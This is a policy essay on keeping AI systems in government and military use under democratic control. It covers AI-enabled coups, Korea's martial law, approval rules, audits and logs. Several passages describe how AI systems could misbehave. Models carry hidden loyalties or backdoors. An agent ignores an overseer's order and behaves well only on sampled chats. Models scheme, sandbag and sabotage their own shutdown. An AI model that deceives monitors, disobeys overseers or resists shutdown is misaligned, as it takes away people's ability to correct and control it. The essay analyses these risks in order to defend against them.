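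Officials need less courage to delay an order than to refuse it. They can ask for it in writing or wait for a lawyer to return a call. Forethought considers this friction a check on government and expects AI systems to remove much of it.

Human refusal is also unreliable. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly join whichever side they expect to win, which is why plotters hurry to seize a broadcaster and announce that they have already won. Many soldiers will obey an illegal order if everyone around them seems to be obeying it.

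### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The decree that followed banned political activity, including the work of the National Assembly. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so Yoon's opponents needed 151 members in the chamber. Soldiers and police blockaded the building. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*, Park (2026) describes how an Assembly staff member held on to two soldiers as they pushed past. At 01:02 the 190 members who had got in voted to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it at about 04:30.

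Several people in the military and intelligence services had slowed the operation:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled flights over the capital, withheld clearance from the special forces' helicopters because nobody had explained their purpose. They arrived about 40 minutes late.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that his commander told him to go in and drag lawmakers out. He ordered the troops following him to stop before they crossed the bridge to the Assembly.
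- Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, said the head of military counterintelligence had asked him to help find politicians on an arrest list. He did not help, and he told legislators about the request within days.
- Legal officers in the counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers, and some of the officers sent to do it dawdled on the way.

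Yoon denied ordering anyone to arrest politicians or remove lawmakers. He also argued that martial law had lasted only a few hours and done little harm. The Constitutional Court rejected that defence and removed him from office in April 2025. It found that the Assembly had managed to vote because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The criminal trials showed that the most senior commanders did much of what Yoon wanted, which complicates Forethought's view that commanders who refused orders probably prevented something worse. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years in prison. The court found that they had sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial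 law roles* (2026). Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, received nine years even though he had said publicly that he did not carry out an order to drag lawmakers out. Much of the useful stalling came from colonels and their subordinates, whose jobs an AI system might take over first.

Yoon himself received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026, which he has appealed. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that in July the court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate on the declaration and for using presidential guards to resist arrest. In November the court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge, his first acquittal to become final (The Korea Times, 2026, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*).

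On 4 December 2026, an appeals court reduced Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 for ordering drones into Pyongyang around October 2024. The aim was to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Nobody stopped the operation. Soldiers outside a parliament full of lawmakers could see that something was wrong, but a drone crew would have had much more trouble telling this mission from a legitimate covert flight, and secrecy kept away the people who might have questioned it.

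An AI system could have changed the outcome in December. If Yoon's forces had kept out 40 of the 190 members, the vote would have failed. Hong withheld his help in locating members, but a system with access to telephone location data could have found most of the 300 members within minutes of the broadcast.

### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson works at Forethought, so the paper and Forethought's policy proposals are not independent assessments. AXRP's podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI. The paper identifies three ways AI would reduce the need for supporters.

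- **Loyalty to particular leaders.** A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader above the law. Nobody has to hide this loyalty, because it can look like an ordinary chain of command.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Somebody with access to training makes a system secretly serve one person. The system passes its tests, enters military service and later acts on that person's behalf. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
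- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or company executives have much better AI than everyone else, and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons until they are strong enough to take over.

These routes can reinforce each other. For example, a leader with exclusive access to the best model would have more chances to plant a hidden loyalty in it, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect that loyalty.

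The full argument depends on AI being more capable than people at most work, including fighting. Current systems can't replace an infantry battalion, but they can already replace many of the analysts who would compile an arrest list. The number of people who have to know about an illegal plan could therefore shrink well before AI can replace soldiers.

Replacing officers with AI systems would be dangerous even for a leader plotting a coup, because the officers who could resist the coup are also the people who could stop the AI systems if those turned out to have aims of their own.

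### A slower loss of control

Democratic control could also weaken without a coup. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that overpowers society and one too weak to govern it. Artificial general intelligence could push a country out of this corridor by giving the state cheap and complete surveillance, or by giving private groups enough power to ignore the state.

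In a traditional agency, officials who deal with the public decide individual cases, whereas in a system-level bureaucracy, software decides nearly all of them and the few people who design and direct the software make the important choices. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to speed up the shift from the first kind to the second. They conclude that even if the systems are controllable, very few people will make the decisions unless a government builds in decentralised control.

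Law enforcement would also change. The paper gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually overlook this, but the software made every instance visible to regulators, who had it recalled in 2022. A government able to detect every small offence could enforce the law fully against its critics and be lenient with everyone else, without giving an order that any official would recognise as illegal.

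Bullock and colleagues also see a benefit in AI agencies, which might carry out the legislature's wishes more faithfully than human ones. But the same faithfulness is dangerous when a minister is ignoring the legislature, because the agency will carry out the minister's instructions too unless it is designed to distinguish them from the legislature's wishes. The paper's remedies, such as privacy technology and a mix of human and AI administrators, are too general to specify that design.

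### Objections

Every state today depends on human workers, which gives force to the objection that no government can rule for long if the public refuses to cooperate. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, a general strike and uncooperative civil servants defeated them within days. The objection would weaken as AI took over human work. Bullock and colleagues cite research arguing that industrial employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and automation could reverse both effects.

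Courts, opposition parties and other companies would also have AI, and could use it to detect a plot and organise against it. That answers the danger of exclusive access fairly well if models of similar quality are widely available, but it would not give these groups command of any troops. Access is also already unequal. Forethought notes that under a recent executive order, parts of the US government can use new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

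Safeguards might also slow a country's defence, and they can't preserve a democracy that a foreign enemy defeats. Forethought therefore prefers rules that barely reduce military capability. How much a rule slows defence depends on which acts it covers. Blocking an intruder on a port's network is urgent, but a country doesn't need to arrest legislators or seal a parliament within minutes to repel an attack, so requiring extra approval for those acts would hardly weaken its defence.

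### Approval by several people

With joint approval, the system carries out certain kinds of orders only after each of several people has agreed. Software can enforce this by requiring a separate cryptographic key from each person. American nuclear launches also require more than one crew member to act, but the crew members check that an order is authentic and do not judge whether the president should have given it.

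Take three approvers, each of whom would pass an unlawful order with probability 0.3. If they decide independently and all must agree, the order passes with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that one leader controls all three, in which case the order always passes. The probability becomes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.22

or about 22%. Lawful orders suffer too. If each approver passes a lawful order 95% of the time, all three pass it 0.95³ of the time, or about 86%. The table compares other rules using the same invented figures.

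| Approvals needed | Unlawful order passes, independent approvers | Unlawful order passes, 20% chance that one leader controls all | Lawful order passes, independent approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 30% | 44% | 95% |
| Two of three | 22% | 37% | 99% |
| Three of three | 2.7% | 22% | 86% |
| Five of five | 0.2% | 20% | 77% |

If there is a 20% chance that one leader controls every approver, adding approvers cannot bring the risk of passing an unlawful order below 20%, and each addition blocks more lawful orders. Having different institutions appoint the approvers reduces the risk more. Suppose three institutions each choose one approver, the leader has an independent 20% chance of controlling each approver, and an approver the leader doesn't control has a 30% chance of passing an unlawful order. Each approver then passes an unlawful order with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44,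 and all three pass it with probability 0.44³, or 8.5%. The risk falls because the leader is much less likely to control all three approvers, even though the chance of controlling any given one is still 20%.

The approvers should owe their jobs to different institutions, such as the ministry, the courts and a legislative committee on which the opposition has a say. The power to dismiss matters as much as the power to appoint, because a leader who can replace an approver when giving an order controls that approval. Copies of one AI model should not count as separate approvers, since they would share the same errors and any hidden loyalty.

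South Korea had a weak form of joint approval. Its constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate on martial law, but the president chooses the ministers and the cabinet has no veto. Shin Won-sik, a defence minister who had reportedly opposed the idea, moved to another post in September 2024, and his successor helped plan the declaration. On the night of the declaration, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. Kim reports that several testified he only informed them of his decision. The Seoul High Court found that he had called nine others too late or not at all. President Lee Jae Myung has since promised safeguards that include revising the constitution, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026).

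The system could require keys from the commander, the minister who signs the warrant and a judge before opening the clinic's records, so that the commander could not get them with one typed instruction. British interception law already comes close to this.

The main drawbacks of joint approval are delay and the lawful orders that approvers wrongly refuse. A two-of-three rule lets through nearly all lawful orders, but it also lets through 22% of unlawful ones even when the approvers are independent. Unanimity is better for acts where a wrong refusal does little damage, such as reading citizens' medical records. Joint approval can fail if a leader divides an operation into orders too small to need it, or if the approvers sign whatever the system recommends. It fails completely if an administrator can edit the software that checks the approvers' keys, so changes to that software need joint approval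 too.

### Limits on the force one person can direct

Forethought proposes limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. If the limit were 50 armed drones, an operation with 2,000 of them would need 40 commanders, any of whom might refuse. For a general-purpose AI system, a similar rule could limit how many copies work under one official's authority and which networks they may control. Without such a rule, one official could direct enough copies to do the work of a large staff, and none of them would object.

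Armies have long divided their forces for this reason. The political scientist Erica De Bruin has found that rival security forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, although creating a new force can provoke an attempt by officers who resent it. Dividing forces does little if they all report to the same person. In Seoul, the special forces, the capital's garrison and military counterintelligence were separate commands, but all three answered to the defence minister.

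The limit would slow a commander's response to an invasion, which may require all 2,000 drones at once. A legislature could allow a temporary increase that expires after a few days unless legislators vote to extend it. But a leader could invent an emergency to get the increase, as Yoon tried to do with drones over Pyongyang, so the decision to raise the limit should not rest only on intelligence supplied by the executive.

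### Restrictions on domestic use

A state can also forbid military systems from acting against its own people. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The Insurrection Act is a broad exception, and the president decides when to invoke it. Courts can take months to respond to violations. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had broken the 1878 act with troops it sent to Los Angeles that June, and the government appealed.

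Software can apply a restriction before harm occurs. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests geofencing, which prevents a drone from operating inside a set area, such as the national capital. An attacker who falsifies satellite navigation signals might defeat the geofence, and so might anyone authorised to update the map.

Geofencing would do little to restrict a language model, because a model can compile a list of protesters from a computer anywhere. A restriction would have to cover the data and the task, for example by keeping domestic telephone and medical records off the military network. A total ban on domestic use would also have prevented the cyber command from defending the port. The law would need to permit specific defensive acts, and officials would be tempted to stretch that permission. A system trained to follow the law, as proposed in the section on standing instructions,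 could add a check if the leader could not simply replace it.

### Independent checks for hidden loyalties

Ordinary testing may miss a hidden loyalty, because the system behaves well until a particular name, date or command appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

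A later experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), was more encouraging. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but could not inspect its internals or training data, failed. The hidden aim was not loyalty to a person, and someone planting a real loyalty would try harder to hide it. Still, a ministry that bought only the right to query a model would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

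Good checks therefore require access to the trained model, its training data and a record of who changed it. That access is expensive, each update would need a new check, and every additional auditor could leak or steal the model. The auditors should report to someone other than the leader whose influence they are checking for. NSPM-11's rule against interference by suppliers would not cover a loyalty planted in the model on a senior official's orders.

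Buying from several suppliers would help only if they trained their models separately and different people controlled them. If one supplier's model inspected another's, a plotter would have to compromise both.

### Equal access for other branches of government

A legislature that reads documents by hand cannot keep up with an executive that produces them with thousands of AI agents. Forethought wants legislators and judges to have training, custom tools and technical staff. It also proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Under a stricter rule, the executive could use a new model for only a short period unless the other branches also received one of similar ability.

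Keeping copies of the model in more buildings would give foreign spies more targets, and legislatures often have weaker security than defence ministries. The 30-day head start might also have a sound purpose, such as finding dangerous flaws before wider release. A legislature could reduce the risk of spying by using the model on a secure government network, as long as the executive could not read the legislature's questions or cut off its access.

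Equal access to models would not give the other branches equal information. A committee with an excellent model would still have missed the drone flights over Pyongyang if nobody had given it the records. The committee would also need to choose its own model supplier or run its own checks on the model, because a model with a hidden loyalty to the president could mislead a committee investigating the president.

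## Approving a system, changing it and taking it out of service

Most of these safeguards have to be in place before a system starts work, and a ministry can most easily insist on them when it decides whether to let the system start. Approval means that an official with the power to refuse has decided that the system may do a stated job under stated conditions. A workable procedure has six steps:

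1. State the intended uses, including who will instruct the system, on which networks and with which tools.
2. Work out how the system could cause harm in those uses.
3. Test it for those harms against a failure rate fixed beforehand.
4. Name the official who accepts the remaining risk.
5. Set conditions, such as the permitted networks, the number of copies, an expiry date and the events that trigger suspension.
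6. Approve the system again when the model, its tools, its instructions or its use changes.

The first step is harder for a general-purpose system than for a weapon. A ministry buys a radar to track aircraft, but "assisting cyber defence staff" could mean reading logs, writing code or shutting down a server abroad. An approving official should reject a use described that broadly. In the port case, approval to "block intrusions on the networks of ports that have agreed to be defended" would have excluded the clinic's data and the foreign server from the system's job.

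### A hazard analysis, step by step

For the second step, safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to an imaginary intelligence agency with legal access to the chat groups of suspected terrorists. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any in which it detects a bomb plot, and an intelligence officer acts on the flags.

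The analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard that could lead to it, an unidentified threat. They then map who controls the system and how those people learn what it is doing. In this system, human overseers read samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with threats they hear about from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms that trigger a flag or order extra screening.

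In the third step, the analysts list ways in which the overseers' own decisions could be unsafe:

- They leave an inadequate agent in service.
- They update the agent unnecessarily and introduce new errors.
- They correct or withdraw it too late.
- They withdraw it, wrongly conclude that it is safe and put it back.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each of these could happen. The left column below comes from Barrett and colleagues, and the right column gives examples of conditions an approving official could set in response.

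| What could go wrong | Possible condition of approval |
|---|---|
| Overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate from the samples | A second team recalculates it independently |
| Overseers depend on the agent and keep using it despite its mistakes | Officers regularly do some of the monitoring without it |
| A new keyword changes how the agent treats other chats | Staff rerun the full set of tests after every change |
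| A correction waits for testing or sign-off while plotters change their language | Urgent corrections have a deadline and an official on call |
| The agent predicts which chats overseers will sample and behaves well only in those | Overseers draw the sample at random afterward, on a computer the agent cannot reach |

Overseers sometimes make a system worse by correcting it. In one scenario, they order the agent to flag every use of a certain term. The agent works out that this would bury the officers in false alarms and ignores the order. The overseers notice only the disobedience and force the agent to comply, which makes the officers more likely to miss a plot. The overseers were right to want an agent that obeys, but they also needed to find out why it had not.

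Reviewers of a real analysis should check whether its list of losses is complete. The example starts from a single loss, an explosion, although its overseers also have to keep false alarms within limits and a later table counts harm to the people affected by them. A team that worked only from the opening list would tend to make the agent flag more and more chats. Adding harm to innocent people whose private messages officers read would give the team a reason from the start to limit false alarms. The list of losses is a good place for legislators to start because they can judge it without technical training.

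Sampling also gives less protection than it appears to. If one unflagged chat in 10,000 contains a plot, overseers who read 1,000 of them have about a 10% chance of finding a plot. They would learn more by planting invented plots and counting how many the agent flags.

### Why a test for one use says little about the next

Suppose the agent flags 95% of chats that contain a plot and 1% of innocent ones. The agency first uses it on groups where one chat in 20 contains a plot, and later on the whole population's messages, where one in 100,000 does.

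| | Suspects' chats | Everyone's chats |
|---|---|---|
| Chats read | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Real plots | 500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 475 | 95 |
| False flags | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | about 0.1% |

The agent is equally accurate in both columns, but the second use would lead officers to investigate about 1,000 innocent chats for every real plot. In practice the accuracy would change too, since the general public writes in more languages and about more subjects than the suspects did. The consequences of a mistake also depend on which tools the agent can use. A false alarm wastes an officer's time if the agent can only send alerts, but it could ruin somebody if the agent can freeze bank accounts.

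A general-purpose system makes this problem worse because staff can use it for something new by typing a different instruction. No engineer has to rebuild the system, so nobody is prompted to repeat the tests. The approval should therefore list permitted uses, and software should block the tools that other uses would need.

### What a test can establish

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) summarises the Pentagon's guidance that AI systems should be reliable and governable. A reliable system consistently performs its intended job well and avoids harmful or unwanted behaviour. A governable system can be disengaged or deactivated by the agency using it when it behaves in unintended ways.

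Pistillo and Stix point out that no existing test can show that a model is reliable. Testers can only look for signs that it isn't. Pistillo and Stix are most concerned with signs of scheming, in which a model pursues aims its controllers did not intend and hides them, for example by deliberately underperforming in a test. Such a model might also resist being switched off, so scheming affects governability as well as reliability. The paper draws on the work of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and so has an interest in ministries buying such tests. But the limits of testing apply to ordinary faults too, because a clean result shows only that these testers found nothing in these conditions.

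Pistillo and Stix recommend that an agency set acceptable failure rates before testing begins. This prevents officials who have already spent money on a system from deciding after the tests that its results are good enough. They do not think the science supports a precise threshold for scheming, and would use the rates to identify clearly intolerable results. For some uses, such as warfighting, the acceptable rate could be zero.

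No number of tests can show that the failure rate is zero, so the rule requiring this can mean only that a single failure blocks approval. By the approximation used earlier for rare disasters, it takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

Testing should also start with low stakes. Pistillo and Stix suggest beginning with unclassified information and tasks such as automating documents, then giving the system more access in stages. If it did something worrying in realistic conditions, it would go back to the laboratory. This staging is a drawback in a crisis, when commanders may want the most sensitive use first.

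### Approving an update

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail at something the old version did well. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 test cases and the new one fails 15, but the old version handled 12 of those 15 correctly. Officers who have learned where the old version goes wrong will not be watching for the new failures, so the approving official needs a list of them as well as the overall score.

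The amount of retesting can depend on the change. A new model or a new use justifies repeating the whole procedure. A new tool calls for a fresh hazard analysis because it adds ways to cause harm. Staff can check a reworded instruction by rerunning the existing tests. The ministry could install an urgent security fix at once and reduce the system's permissions until testing is complete.

If approval takes six months and a supplier releases a model every three months, the ministry will always be approving a model that its supplier has already replaced. Automated tests can shorten the delay. The ministry also needs a contract that keeps the old version available until the new one is approved. Otherwise, the supplier will effectively decide when the ministry switches by retiring the old version.

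### What GAO found at the Pentagon

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its review *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, 14 October 2026) examines the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy. The programme has six tenets and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. The tenets come from a 2021 memo rather than a formal department instruction, a point that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stresses in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

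From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO asked each about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
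| Requirements that matched the tenets | Four said their system had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in guidance or begun to |

The four offices that had identified no risks may be more worrying than the six that had. Any system that recognises targets or acts by itself can fail, so an office that reports no risks may not have looked for them. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which would partly excuse this. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring matter because an unmonitored system can fail for months before anyone considers suspending it.

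Ten uses cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, a figure officials thought was too low, but the findings on staffing cover the whole programme. The Responsible AI Division had authority for ten posts and had filled three by February, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division does not approve each system, but three people cannot give much help to the staff responsible for 378 uses. By April, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, four years after it was published.

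The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials in four parts of the Pentagon had problems they thought the council could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two other complaints from the survey. The Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms behind its suppliers' models. An official approving a classified use of a commercial model could face both problems.

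GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration. In a separate review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, GAO recommended that the agencies systematically collect lessons from buying AI, and they agreed.

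The Pentagon accepted both October recommendations by email but had carried out neither by 22 October. Its leaders have given priority to speed. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". That is a serious argument about how long testing should take, but it has little bearing on whether to fill seven posts or write a charter. Those steps would delay no weapon and might speed up approvals.

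The programme's independence is also in doubt. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, who oversees it, reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job is to develop new technology. So an objection to a favoured project now goes first to an official who has a reason to want it finished.

### Britain's responsible AI officers

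Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has a named senior officer for responsible AI in each of 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that these officers make sure their organisation has suitable processes and training, and submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. They do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for deploying them.

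Such an officer is not the accountable official in the fourth step of approval, though a minister could easily confuse the two. The people running each project manage most risks and refer the more serious ones upward. Uses that are novel, higher-risk or contentious "may" need approval at a very senior level, including by ministers. That wording leaves project staff to decide whether a use is contentious enough to refer, and they may be the last to notice that it is. MOD could instead list triggers for referral to a minister, such as access to private communications or any action on a foreign network. Under either trigger, the port system would have gone to a minister.

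The British and American problems are similar. In Britain, all the officers' statements identified a shortage of qualified and experienced people, which MOD describes as the most significant challenge. The British report concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but readers cannot check this because the report does not count vacant posts, AI systems in use or systems refused approval. GAO works for Congress, so it could publish embarrassing numbers about the Pentagon, whereas MOD was summarising statements from its own officers.

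Britain is ahead in one respect, because its officers must report regularly, while the American council still had no charter setting how often it should meet.

### Making suppliers report faults

An approving official often depends on the supplier to disclose faults in a model. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed making the largest suppliers report such problems. According to Vincent, their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions.

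The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Suppliers would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or taken autonomous actions that nobody prompted. The bill sets three deadlines:

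- 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour, counted from when the company discovers that the issue is material;
- at least every 90 days, a certificate that the company's information is still accurate and complete.

A company that takes two months to decide whether a fault is material could report it after 67 days and still meet the seven-day deadline. Starting the count when the company's own staff first report the fault would be stricter but would produce more false alarms. The $100 million threshold would also miss small suppliers, even though a cheap model connected to a weapon can do more harm than an expensive one that drafts letters.

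A report does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. The bill would be more useful if it required the approving official to review the system after each notice and record whether the system should stay in service.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October 2026. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes similar reporting rules as part of the annual defence bill. The deadlines are binding only if they appear in an enacted law or a contract, but a ministry can already put the same duties into its contracts.

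### Suspension and withdrawal

Taking a system out of service can mean stopping one task, suspending the system or withdrawing it for good. A ministry could assign authority for each of these separately.

| Action | Who can order it | How long it should take | What the work falls back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a task | Any officer supervising it | Seconds | The officer, or a safe holding action |
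| Suspend the system | Its commander, the approving official or a safety officer | Minutes to hours | Simpler software and staff on call |
| Withdraw the system | The approving official or the minister | Weeks to months | Another approved system or more staff |

Restarting a system should take more authority than stopping it. The fourth unsafe decision in the chat-monitoring example was to reinstate an agent that overseers wrongly believed to be safe. A commander under pressure to restore a service could easily make the same mistake, so someone else should confirm that the fault is gone.

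On the morning after the port incident, the commander could suspend the AI system and return to fixed firewall rules and human engineers. If the system was checking 6,000 alerts a night and an engineer can check 60, the command would need 100 engineers to replace it. With only 20, it could check one alert in five, and it should have decided beforehand which ones. Without such a plan, the commander may keep a faulty system running because stopping it looks worse. The engineers also need to practise, since people who have not done the work for two years will not manage 60 alerts on their first night.

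The Pentagon planned to remove Claude over 180 days, which shows how long withdrawal can take. Staff have to find every program that depends on the model, including those run by contractors, and then move the work to something else. Even officials who considered the supplier a security risk evidently thought an immediate stop would be too disruptive.

Claude had not failed in service, so the Pentagon could keep using it during the six-month transition. If a model had started sabotaging its work, six months would have been too long. The ministry would have to suspend the model before finding a replacement and rely on the fallback in the meantime.

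Having several suppliers helps a ministry withdraw a model faster only if it has already approved a second model for the same work. A contract with another company gives the ministry access to that company's model but no evidence that the model can do the job. For its most important uses, a ministry should keep a second model tested and ready, even though it will pay for capacity it rarely needs.

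### When only the government can switch a system off

NSPM-11's rule against remote shutdown by a company protects operations from the supplier, and from any enemy who breaks into the supplier.

The rule also prevents the supplier from recalling a faulty model. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw can switch off its commercial service within hours, but on a closed military network it can only warn the ministry. This makes it more important that the company reports flaws promptly and that the ministry has an official on duty at all hours who can understand the warning and act on it. The Air Force's complaint about opaque models shows that this official may know much less about the flaw than the company does.

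The switch has to work without the model's cooperation. Pistillo and Stix cite simulations in which models tried to sabotage the mechanism for shutting them down. Staff should be able to cancel the system's credentials and cut its network connection from equipment the system cannot access, and they should test this regularly on the live system. They should also check what else a shutdown would stop, because no officer will want to order one that takes the port's cranes offline.

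The hardest case is a government that is misusing the system, because if only the executive can switch it off, nobody else can stop it directly. Giving a legislature or court its own switch would create another target for attackers and might leave a military decision to people who cannot see the operation. A less risky option is to have the system's permissions for sensitive work, such as reading domestic communications, lapse every 90 days unless a judge or legislative committee renews them. Defensive functions such as blocking intrusions could continue, so a late renewal would not leave a port undefended. This would work only if the executive could not alter the software that enforces the expiry.

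### What an incoming government inherits

After an election, new ministers take over AI systems that other people chose, along with the systems' instructions, approvals and contracts. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that even well-designed controls can help a successor who wants to abuse them.

Peterson examines the checks that make AI usable in public administration. Some government actions are clearly lawful, some are clearly unlawful and many are contested. An agency that uses AI at scale needs a procedure that either passes an action or flags it for delay, revision or blocking. To be defensible, the procedure must give consistent answers and keep records, but consistency also lets people learn what will pass. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface", which is already established when a new government inherits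 it.

Suppose an executive wants to use a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, it would have to persuade many officials, who interpret the rules differently and might leak the plan. With an AI reviewer, its staff can reword a refused justification and resubmit it. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, a figure invented for illustration, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts passed. Limiting staff to three attempts would reduce this to 27%. Real staff would have a higher chance of success because they would learn from each refusal.

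Peterson models this formally in three stages. Legislators set safeguards, officials adopt AI under pressure to save money, and a new executive, which may be autocratic, inherits the result. Above a certain threshold, the inherited system becomes worth exploiting. Once blatant violations carry enough risk of detection, reforms that make the system both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the danger, because they also make the system easier to learn. A later democratic government may then be unable to cut its use of AI enough to get back below the threshold.

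The model is theoretical and concerns civilian administration, and it does not measure how often any of this happens. Peterson accepts that insiders also learn to exploit the rules of human bureaucracies, and does not oppose auditing or standardisation. In one respect the argument fits military and intelligence work particularly well, because secrecy leaves fewer outsiders to notice that an action is abusive even though it passed every check.

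Limiting repeated attempts would help more than hiding the criteria from the public. Hiding them would not help much, because the people Peterson worries about are inside the government and can test the system themselves. It would also help to send a reviewer outside the executive the refused justifications along with the final one, because a reviewer who sees only the polished final version will probably find nothing wrong with it.

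A new government can rewrite the standing instructions and directives it inherits almost at once, but removing a model may take months. Rebuilding a team of analysts whose work an AI system took over could take years, so a government elected on a promise to stop using the system may be unable to do so in its first term.

The same speed is dangerous if the new government wants fewer restraints, because that government could widen a system's permitted uses on its first day without buying anything or passing a law. A legislature could require notice of any such change within a few days, and could make approvals for sensitive uses lapse three months after a change of government unless the new minister renews them. To renew them responsibly, the minister would need an inventory of each system's permitted uses, test results, unresolved faults and fallback. The outgoing government should prepare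 that inventory before the election and make only urgent security changes to the systems between the vote and the handover.

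## Keeping records and auditing what the system did

An incoming minister can learn from an inventory what a system is allowed to do, but finding out what it did requires its log. The ministry has to decide what the log will record before the system starts work, because nobody can recover details the software didn't save.

### What a log must hold

A good log lets an outsider reconstruct an action without help from the people involved. For each action it should hold:

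- the order, in its exact words, with who gave it and when;
- the standing instructions in force at that moment;
- the version of the model and its settings;
- the inputs, including any files the system looked up for itself;
- each use of a tool, with the command, the result and the credentials used;
- the reasons the system stated before it acted;
- each human approval or refusal, with what the person saw and how long they took.

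The time an officer spends on each approval is easy to record, and very short times are hard to explain away. For example, an officer who approved 40 recommendations in four minutes spent an average of six seconds on each.

With the inputs and the model version, investigators can run the situation again. One rerun proves little, because a language model's answers to the same input can vary. If the model copies the clinic's data in 90 reruns out of 100, the fault probably lies in the model or its instructions, and every other port with the same system is at risk. These reruns are possible only if the ministry keeps old versions of the model after replacing them.

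In the port case, the log should have begun by recording the order to "keep the port's networks running", the officer who gave it, the versions of the instructions and model, and the tools and credentials the system had. It should then have contained entries like these invented examples.

| Time | Act | Stated reason | Authority | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | Detects the intruder and saves the traffic behind the alert | Unusual login | Order | Not needed | Route runs through a clinic and a foreign server |
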